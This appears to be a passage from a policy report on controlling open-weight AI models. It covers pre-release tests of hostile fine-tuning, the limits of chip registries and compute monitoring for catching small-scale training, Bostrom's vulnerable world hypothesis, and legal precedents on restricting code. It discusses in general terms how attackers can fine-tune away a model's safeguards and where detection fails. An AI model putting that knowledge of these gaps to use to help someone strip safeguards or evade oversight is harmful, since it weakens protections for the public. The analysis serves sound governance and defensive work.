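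Wallace and colleagues also compared the gpt-oss model they had retrained for harm with the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. The retrained model was only slightly better at biology, if at all. They did not retrain the Chinese models for harm, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. The study also gives little evidence of how dangerous the Chinese models, which anyone could already download, could become if retrained.

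A test like this can establish only that a capable team, with a certain budget and the methods of the day, failed to make a model dangerous. Later attackers may still succeed, because the weights remain available and attack methods keep improving. If the cost of post-training fell by a factor of three each year, as the computation needed for pretraining seems to have done, OpenAI's million-dollar attack would cost about $37,000 after three years.

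Comparing each model with those already available can also miss a gradual increase in danger. If each model is slightly better than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own adds little to the danger, but the total increase after ten releases may be large. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

Few developers have published tests of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most popular open model families of 2025, and only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss described such a test before release. The other developers may have run tests without reporting them. Özcan and colleagues point out that OpenAI's test was voluntary and internal. It also had no outside oversight, though a law could require both the test and the oversight.

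Attitudes may be changing in China. The report on GLM-4.5, which Z.ai released in 2025, mentioned no tampering tests. In November 2026, Z.ai and the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which says worst-case fine-tuning tests are necessary before an open release. Under the framework, developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and suspend the release if the risk is unacceptable. Because developers can't monitor users after an open release, the framework sets a stricter limit for open models than for closed ones.

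The framework presents Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of caution. The company let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Such a delay gives the developer a chance to cancel the release and gives defenders a head start, but it does not make the weights any harder to alter once they are published.

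### Models already in circulation

None of these methods can be applied to copies that people already have. A developer can publish a safer version of an old model, but nobody has to switch to it, and someone planning harm has a good reason not to. Filtering a new model's training data therefore helps only if the new model would otherwise be more dangerous than the old ones. Removing a piece of biology from GLM-6 protects nobody if people can already get it from GLM-5.3.

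If nine developers filter dangerous material out of their training data and a tenth publishes an equally capable model without filtering, an attacker will use the tenth model. Filtering can still be worthwhile, because it is cheap and the next generation of models may be the first to contain truly dangerous knowledge. But filtering would have to start before that generation is pretrained, and every developer of leading open models would have to do it.

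## Whether small-scale training can be detected

Developers can't add safeguards to copies of a model that people already have, so a government that wanted to stop people from retraining those copies would have to find out who was doing it. Most of the proposed detection tools are meant to find large data centres or smuggled chips, and even a tool that does either well may miss a student fine-tuning a model.

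### What each tool can notice

A leading company's data centre is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the building, infrared cameras can pick up its heat, and the power company knows how much electricity it uses.

Electricity records can also point to smaller projects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, which is roughly what 120 American homes use. Sixteen H100s, with their servers and cooling, might use an eighth as much, which would look odd in a house but normal in a small factory. A two-hour fine-tune on a gaming card uses about one kilowatt-hour, less than a tumble dryer uses for one load.

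A large electricity bill doesn't show that someone is training AI, because climate simulations and financial modelling can use as much power. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working. The table uses those ratings and adds whistleblowers and police work, which need no special hardware.

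| Tool | Smallest thing it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | A large data centre | Works now |
| Electricity records | A cluster that uses far more power than its building should | Works now, but can't identify AI |
| Chip registry | One registered chip that has gone missing | Near-term |
| Location checks | One chip in the wrong country | Near-term, using software |
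| Time-limited chip licences | One chip running without permission | Needs research |
| Counters built into chips | One chip's total computation | Needs research |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | One customer renting one chip | Near-term |
| Inspections | Anything at the address inspectors visit | Works now |
| Whistleblowers | Any project that a second person knows about | Works now |
| Police work | One person who talks, publishes or causes harm | Works now |

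Several of these tools can detect a single chip, but not how it is being used. A registry records the chip's owner, a location check gives its rough position, and a counter adds up its operations. All three could give the same results whether the chip was training a model to write fraudulent emails or to summarise hospital records.

Ansari considers eight of the 20 mechanisms at least partly usable now, including cloud companies' billing records, customs data on chip shipments, export controls and inspections. One of the most speculative is a chip that would start a large training run only after several governments had approved it with cryptographic signatures. The mechanisms most useful for checking a treaty are generally the least developed.

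By one estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop counters, and it would take another four years for enough chips with counters to come into use. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, it will be 400 to 6,600 times lower by then. A project that needs a supervised data centre today might then need only a few old chips without counters.

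### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would assign every advanced chip an ID and record each change of owner until the chip was destroyed. This is feasible for data-centre chips because few factories can make them and a few companies buy most of them.

Gaming cards far outnumber data-centre AI chips. By rough estimates, manufacturers sell at least 30 million desktop graphics cards a year, and people keep them for several years, so well over 100 million are probably in use. Data-centre AI chips probably number in the low tens of millions. Many gaming cards have too little memory to fine-tune a useful model, but a registry of the rest would still mostly list private households. The police could use it to look up a card's owner, but would have no reason to suspect one owner more than another.

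Location checks use the speed of light. A server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. Repeating the check from servers in different places narrows down the chip's location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and H100s already have secure hardware that could sign the answers.

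The American government is mainly interested in these checks for catching smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

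Nvidia has since provided some evidence that he was right. On 30 November it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install software that estimates where their chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is probably less than 1% of those in use.

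CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. Its *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) concludes that location checks would make smuggling more expensive and give investigators leads, at a significant but feasible cost. It also finds serious shortcomings, and recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads. The bill doesn't guarantee inspections. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that they are only one of several methods the Commerce Department could choose, and that the text calls for "periodic" visits instead of surprise ones. A smuggler who knew the date could move the chips beforehand.

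Even a perfect system for verifying chips' locations would do little about small-scale training at home. A chip that someone bought legally in Ohio and uses there would pass every check, whatever its owner was training.

### Licences and counters inside the chip

A time-limited licence works like the periodic check-ins that Gomes proposes. In one version, a chip whose licence ran out would drop to 1% of its normal speed, so an authority could slow down a stolen or smuggled chip without finding it. But to stop a harmful fine-tune this way, the authority would have to know whose licence to refuse.

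A counter on the chip could record even a 20-minute fine-tune. One design would put 10,000 tiny security circuits on each chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. But they would also record every harmless job of that size, the same problem a very low compute threshold has.

Proposals for compute controls usually target much larger projects. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide "pause button" made up of chip licences, registries and identity checks. One limit it mentions is a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s.

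The owner of a chip can also tamper with it. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering is expensive and leaves evidence an inspector could find later. This standard is sensible for a data centre that expects inspectors, but it offers little protection against someone with one card at home, where no inspector is likely to look.

Foreign governments may also object to licences, because whoever renewed them could shut down part of another country's economy. Ansari considers this political problem harder than the engineering. Nobody has worked out in detail how several governments could share that power.

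### Rented chips

Cloud companies can record which chips a customer rents and for how long. They can also use software to recognise AI training from its pattern of power use, network traffic and processor activity. In one set of tests, the software recognised training with 95% accuracy, though the customers were not trying to disguise their work.

Detecting training is not enough to find harmful training, because nearly all training is legal. Suppose a cloud company handles a million short training jobs in a month, and ten of them are harmful. Software that detected every training job without error would give the company a list of a million jobs to investigate.

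Companies could instead add up each customer's chip-hours and look more closely at anyone approaching a legal limit. If a warning were set at 10% of MIRI's proposed monitoring threshold, a customer could use one H100 for about 700 hours before triggering it, which is enough time to run the 20-minute fine-tune about 2,000 times.

The newest American rule on rented chips also concerns large customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued it in November to stop companies from avoiding export controls by renting chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing on advanced chips to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. One chip rented for 20 minutes is unlikely to count as significant.

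### Projects large enough to notice

A hidden project somewhere between a student's computer and a data centre would be a better target. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulation to estimate that a developer could exceed the strictest proposed threshold, MIRI's ban above 10^24 FLOP, for under $2 million with hardware below the registration limit. Rahman, who works at MIRI, also judged how well different countermeasures would work against such a project:

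| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
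| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |

Rahman recommends the first four. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, since nobody has yet had to enforce a limit like this, but the reasoning is persuasive.

A chip registry works well because a hidden project is less efficient than an open one and so needs more chips, which leaves more to detect. But a registry can't cover chips that people bought before it existed, and most of those lack the hardware for strong location checks.

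Under MIRI's draft, whether a cluster must be registered depends only on how fast its chips are. Rahman would add a memory limit, requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 FLOP by about half and force the developer to use more sites. An ordinary research workstation, or a server with eight chips, would still be exempt.

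Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a project as it grows. Suppose that each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is 6% with three people, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200. Rewards could raise these chances. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and its programme has recovered billions of dollars.

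Congress may create a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling. On 20 May the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*), which would pay people who report smuggling and protect them from retaliation (Rocco, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The bill covers breaches of export controls, and Rahman wants a parallel programme for illegal training runs.

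The United States and Russia agreed to 18 short-notice inspections a year of each other's nuclear sites, which is a useful precedent for checking a few hundred data centres. Inspectors need to know where the data centres are. Tax and police investigators can supply some of the addresses, since a company that buys millions of dollars' worth of chips leaves invoices, bank transfers and delivery records. Inspectors may also find evidence of other sites at the ones they visit.

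### One fine-tune on a computer at home

A student who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a gaming card may leave none of these traces. The student bought the card legally, perhaps years ago, rents nothing, uses little electricity and needs no help. Ansari quotes a judgement that fine-tuning is so widespread that tracking it is "impractical for regulators", which seems right even when the fine-tuning is done on rented servers.

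The police would therefore have to rely on what the student did before or after training the model. The student might ask for advice on a forum or boast to a friend. Someone who uploads a modified model leaves an account, an internet address and a file that others can examine. Someone who uses the model to commit a crime creates victims, messages and payments, and the police may find the model when they seize the computer for another reason.

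Such evidence is often good enough to catch people who commit repeated crimes. If each fraud has a 5% chance of leading the police to the culprit, someone who commits 50 has a 92% chance of getting caught. But a group planning a single catastrophic attack would not give the police repeated chances, and evidence from the attack itself would come too late to prevent it.

Safeguards on the use of models have a similar gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor or control models during use and finds that 15 rely on technology that companies already sell. But the ratings are for models run by a commercial provider, so they don't apply to someone running a model at home.

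Ordinary policing can make illegal small-scale training risky, especially for people who want customers or an audience, but it can't come close to preventing all such training. Suppose that 100 groups a year would each cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped them. To keep the chance of even one success below 1% a year, the police would have to stop each group with a probability of 99.99%, and no police force is that reliable against any ordinary crime.

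### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a government would have to do to achieve that kind of reliability. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, unless that civilisation takes extraordinary precautions.

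Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have made a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

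Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would soon make it too. If he explained to them why they shouldn't publish, he would reveal the secret. A government could close every physics department, but people would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could try to confiscate all glass, metal and batteries, but these are everywhere, and some people would hide them. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed even in the optimistic version of this story.

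He argues that we were lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make, and may not be so lucky next time. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

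- Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everybody condemns.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve the most serious problems that require them to cooperate.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the people who would do this the "apocalyptic residual", and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If only one in a thousand of those had the necessary skill, there would still be eight, and punishment would not deter them.

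A technology can be a black ball even if it is harder to use than the glass-and-metal bomb. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a disease that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

### Constant surveillance and its price

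Bostrom thinks governments facing a technology like this would need "preventive policing", which means watching people closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an attack. He describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. AI systems would analyse the recordings as they came in and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could question the wearer or send the police.

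This system could catch the student with the gaming card. The authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, because the cameras would show them what people typed and what was on their screens.

Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world economic output. At today's population, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumed future price, and it leaves out the harm to people who did nothing wrong. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, officers would have to deal with 800,000 innocent people. Bostrom imagines that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

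Every country would have to take part, because one that refused could become a base for attackers. Domestic surveillance would therefore require a world authority that could overrule governments that objected. A pivotal act is supposed to give a similar guarantee by disabling the hardware instead of watching its owners.

By the time the danger was obvious, it might also be too late to start building a surveillance system. Bostrom notes that building one would take years, while a dangerous discovery could spread in days. The system could be built in advance and left mostly switched off, but he accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for any future government that wanted to use it. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use might reduce the risk of misuse.

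Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect dictators from revolt, help an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual lives or opinions, and make everyone more cautious about what they say. A world government controlled by the wrong people might never lose power. He thinks the possibility of a black ball is a reason to build the system, to be weighed against these dangers, but he doesn't conclude that governments should build it. He suggests beginning with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories.

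Constant surveillance of private training would make sense only if a model on modest hardware could let a small group devastate civilisation, and if no narrower measure could stop the group. Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He lists AI among several fields that might one day give governments a strong reason to attack first, but he doesn't say that it is a technology like easy nukes.

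### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see data showing such a trend, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks and had looked for a strong upward trend in the damage done by small actors but found none.

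This is a good reason not to build the Panopticon on the basis of a supposed trend. It is weaker evidence against a black ball, which might appear suddenly after a long period without change. For example, a record of damage up to 1944 would not have predicted the atomic bomb.

Hanson also complains that Bostrom looks for new reasons to want stronger government without looking equally hard for new dangers in it. Bostrom says he left out most of the drawbacks because they are already well known, but Hanson thinks there may be others that nobody has noticed. He cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, and worries that unlikely, extreme scenarios are a poor guide to policy. Someone can always imagine an equally extreme disaster caused by too much government, and it is hard to compare the two.

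In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a later reply, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance might create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after being persecuted during China's Cultural Revolution. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalise a significant share of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so reducing totalitarianism would also reduce their number.

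A novel is weak evidence for how often surveillance leads people to attempt attacks, and the effect would have to be very large to make surveillance counterproductive. If surveillance stopped 90% of attacks but doubled the number of people attempting them, the number of successful attacks would still fall by 80%. But if the system later broke down, twice as many people would want to attack.

Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that governments can identify the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. He thinks this would be more sensible than leaving invention to chance and then policing the results, though he admits that predicting a whole field of technology is very difficult. For open models, tests like the one OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss serve a similar purpose on a smaller scale. If such a test showed that a model was a black ball, the developer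 could keep it private, and nobody would have to monitor millions of home computers for copies of it.

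## What happened when governments restricted code and files

A law to keep a dangerous model private would have to restrict publishing a computer file. The United States has tried this before, with encryption software, gun designs and nuclear research, and Britain and the European Union have recently banned certain image models. These cases make it fairly clear what American courts permit, but the effects of bans are less clear because people have rarely measured how much a ban reduced copying or use.

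### Encryption software

In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence. The government came to treat posting it on the internet as an export, because foreigners could download it. Officials wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a doctoral student at Berkeley and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department said he needed a licence for the program, for the academic paper describing it, and for a set of instructions in English. Bernstein sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The case concerned source code, the form of a program that people read and write before other software translates it into instructions a computer can run. The court found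 that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak, and American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech.

The government replied that source code can also control a computer. The court answered that being partly functional doesn't remove a text's constitutional protection. It then applied three safeguards that the Supreme Court had required in a 1965 case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*:

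- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The government must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove its case there.

The encryption rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal a final refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit also cited evidence that software vendors had stopped criticising the system in public because they depended on the goodwill of its officials.

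Bernstein's victory has little formal authority. Later in 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. But the Commerce Department had just relaxed its rules, so the judges sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new ones, according to the opinion on Justia. Neither case left a binding appeals-court ruling that the licensing system was unconstitutional.

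The controls did affect ordinary users. American companies sold foreigners web browsers with 40-bit encryption keys, while Americans could get 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the foreign version was vastly easier to break. In 1995 a French student broke one of its keys in about eight days with borrowed computers. Most people use whatever encryption their browser provides, so millions had weak encryption for years.

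Anyone who wanted strong encryption could still get it. The program PGP had been circulating online since 1991. The rules exempted printed source code, so volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of PGP code from legally exported books and turned them back into working software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University and a private laboratory counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, of which at least 167 used strong encryption. American controls had left room for foreign suppliers, and critics now say controls on open models would do the same.

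Intelligence agencies may have thought a few years of weak default encryption worth having, even if careful targets avoided it. But the weakness remained after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that roughly a quarter of the web servers offering secure connections still accepted keys short enough for the old export rules, and that attackers could exploit this.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

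In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days, the State Department told the company to take them down, citing arms-export rules. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and file-sharing sites had copies.

New Jersey's attorney general then threatened to sue the company in July 2018. It took the files off its website but mailed them to customers on memory sticks for several months. That November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer. The company put the files back online in 2020, but it now screens visitors and refuses people abroad and New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence.

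Defense Distributed's lawsuit produced the most important recent ruling on code. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, held that the First Amendment covers some code but not "purely functional code". The opinion, reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time to File a Petition* (2026), makes a comparison with bank robbery, which may be an excellent way to teach someone how to rob banks but which nobody has a right to commit. To decide whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code, judges must consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what, if anything, it communicates.

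The court did not decide whether gun files pass this test. It dismissed the case because the company had not explained what its files did or expressed, and had turned down a chance to add the missing facts. Everytown, a gun-control group whose lawyers supported New Jersey, called its account *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. That title overstates the ruling, since a publisher with a better complaint might win. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the ruling even improves technology companies' chances of claiming protection, if judges find their code expressive.

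The judges also rejected the argument that the law was too vague, because the law covers only digital models that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. It would be harder to write an AI law this narrowly. A general-purpose language model can draft a letter or help with a crime, so a ban on weights that "may be used" for harm could cover nearly all such models.

The case may not be over. In August, Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to hear it. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the justices asked for a response and the state filed one on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026).

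New Jersey's law clearly changed how the original publisher behaves. It is much less clear whether the law kept the files from people who wanted them, because a resident can get a copy from a friend in another state or from a site that doesn't check.

### Nuclear secrets

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person works alone and has never seen a classified document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

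In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would violate the magazine's rights, but wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

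A government could use the same reasoning to stop the release of a model that might kill millions of people. One trial judge's temporary order is weak precedent, but it suggests that a judge who believes the danger is that great may set aside the courts' usual suspicion of prior restraints.

In the 1960s, more than a decade before Morland's article, the government's Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of weapons to design an atomic bomb using only public information. After about three years they had a design that experts judged credible. The experiment gives some evidence of how well secrecy worked, since secrecy about the design had not stopped a small, determined group.

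Secrecy may still have slowed weapons development. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 but did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968. As far as anyone knows, no small group has built a nuclear weapon, mainly because the materials are hard to get. Someone who has a weapon design must still build the weapon, whereas a downloaded model already works. The success of nuclear controls is therefore better evidence for controlling chips or dangerous biological materials than for controlling weights that people already have.

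### Laws on image models made for abuse

Britain's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, applies directly to AI models that people have altered. It makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The offence covers anything made or adapted for this purpose, including programs, services and electronic information, so a file of model weights would count. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model to produce such images therefore commits a crime even if they never share it. Possessing an ordinary image model is not an offence, although another person could misuse the same file.

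People can defend themselves by showing that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. When the law was still a bill, the UK government also planned to give ministers the power to let approved organisations possess these generators to test them. Researchers need an exemption like this because the law would otherwise punish people for trying to find out what a model can do.

A separate offence covers making, adapting or supplying tools that create intimate images of people without their consent, often called "nudification" tools. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* does not list possession as part of this offence. Both offences apply to individuals as well as companies, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

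It is too early to judge from prosecutions how well these offences work. Ministers still had to bring many of the Act's new offences into force after a second batch of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences*. The Act also lets border officers make travellers unlock their devices if the officers reasonably suspect them of carrying abuse images, and these searches may uncover some illegal generators.

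The EU's ban works more like a product-safety rule. It is part of the AI Act and began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented. Under the deal negotiators reached in May, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such images, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports. The ban also covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations and people who use AI systems. Companies that break the Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

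The AI Act exempts most free and open-source systems from its rules but not from its bans, so developers of open image models will have to work out what counts as "reasonable safety measures". No known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning, so a strict interpretation could keep some open image models off the EU market. Under a lenient one, people could still turn these models into nudification tools at home, and that would be a matter for national criminal law because the Act exempts personal use. The ban is only days old, so nobody can yet tell which interpretation regulators will choose.

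### Removals by hosting sites

Private companies had acted before these laws. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies that objected to the site's sexual content. Researchers at Oxford had recently counted almost 35,000 such models publicly available, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

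If the two counts are roughly comparable, about one in seven models reappeared on the next obvious site within two months. Others may have moved to private chat groups or smaller sites, and the most popular models were presumably the most likely to survive. Losing the main site still probably put off many casual users, who now had to know where to look. The payment companies needed no new law to do this because Civitai could not easily run a business without them, but they have no such power over a volunteer who shares files for free.

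Removing a single popular model seems to achieve much less. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image model, from Hugging Face. Other users soon posted a copy on the same site.

### Whether weights are speech

American courts have not yet decided whether model weights count as speech. Rulings about source code only partly settle the question, because nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, concludes that weights are mainly instructions for machines, so developers have no general right to publish them. The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files supports this conclusion, since weights look functional on most of the factors the court told judges to consider.

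Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression in order to produce more of it. The government could then restrict them only under strict scrutiny, by showing that a rule serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than it must. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, doubting that a chatbot's answers are messages from one human to another but accepting that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

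Rozenshtein's view seems the stronger one when a file's users only want to run it. It is weaker when researchers publish weights for others to study, because the weights are then part of a scientific exchange, as Bernstein's program was.

Even if weights are speech, the government might be able to restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient than strict scrutiny and is used for laws that limit speech without targeting its message. Gomes therefore exaggerates in saying that courts have consistently applied strict scrutiny to limits on publishing code.

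Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

Vagle argued in October that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible, because a licensing law without them could be struck down years later if a court decided that weights are speech, and by then companies might have published the models it was meant to hold back. The protections would be useful even if weights are not speech, since they would make it harder for officials to punish a critic or help a favoured company by refusing a licence.

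The *Freedman* safeguards would be awkward to apply to AI, though. A short deadline might not leave enough time to test what a model could do after hostile fine-tuning. The government would also have to prove that a model was dangerous before anyone had used it to do harm. The Senate's draft bill provides for judicial review, but if the developer has to start the case, it would not meet *Freedman*'s third requirement, that the government go to court first.

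### Which rules are most exposed

A requirement to get approval before publishing is the most vulnerable in an American court, especially when it applies to research papers, which everyone agrees are speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They call classifying AI research a "classic" prior restraint and limits on open release an "administrative" one. MIRI calls the project a starting point for further work in Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*. If Mark and Scher are right, MIRI's proposed limits on publishing research would be harder to defend in court than its limits on training.

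A ban on possessing weights would be much easier to defend if they are tools than if they are speech, since governments already forbid people to own certain weapons and drugs. For speech, the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that a state can't punish someone for having obscene films at home, although in 1990 it allowed states to ban possession of child abuse images. A narrow American version of Britain's offence might therefore survive in court, but a ban on possessing any capable open model probably would not. Police would also normally need a warrant to search a home for the weights.

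Bans on harmful use are the safest legally. A fraudster can be convicted even if a language model wrote the emails, because the crime is the fraud. Rules on tools built for crime are nearly as safe. The Third Circuit said that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment, and a model fine-tuned only to break into computers would be a similar case.

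Courts most readily accept the rules that take effect latest. Controls on publication take effect early enough to prevent a catastrophe, but the government would need stronger evidence to justify them than it would for any other rule.

These limits come from American law. Britain has already passed a possession offence that might be hard to defend in US courts, and China's government can refuse permission for a release without meeting anything like the *Freedman* test.

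### Casual users and determined ones

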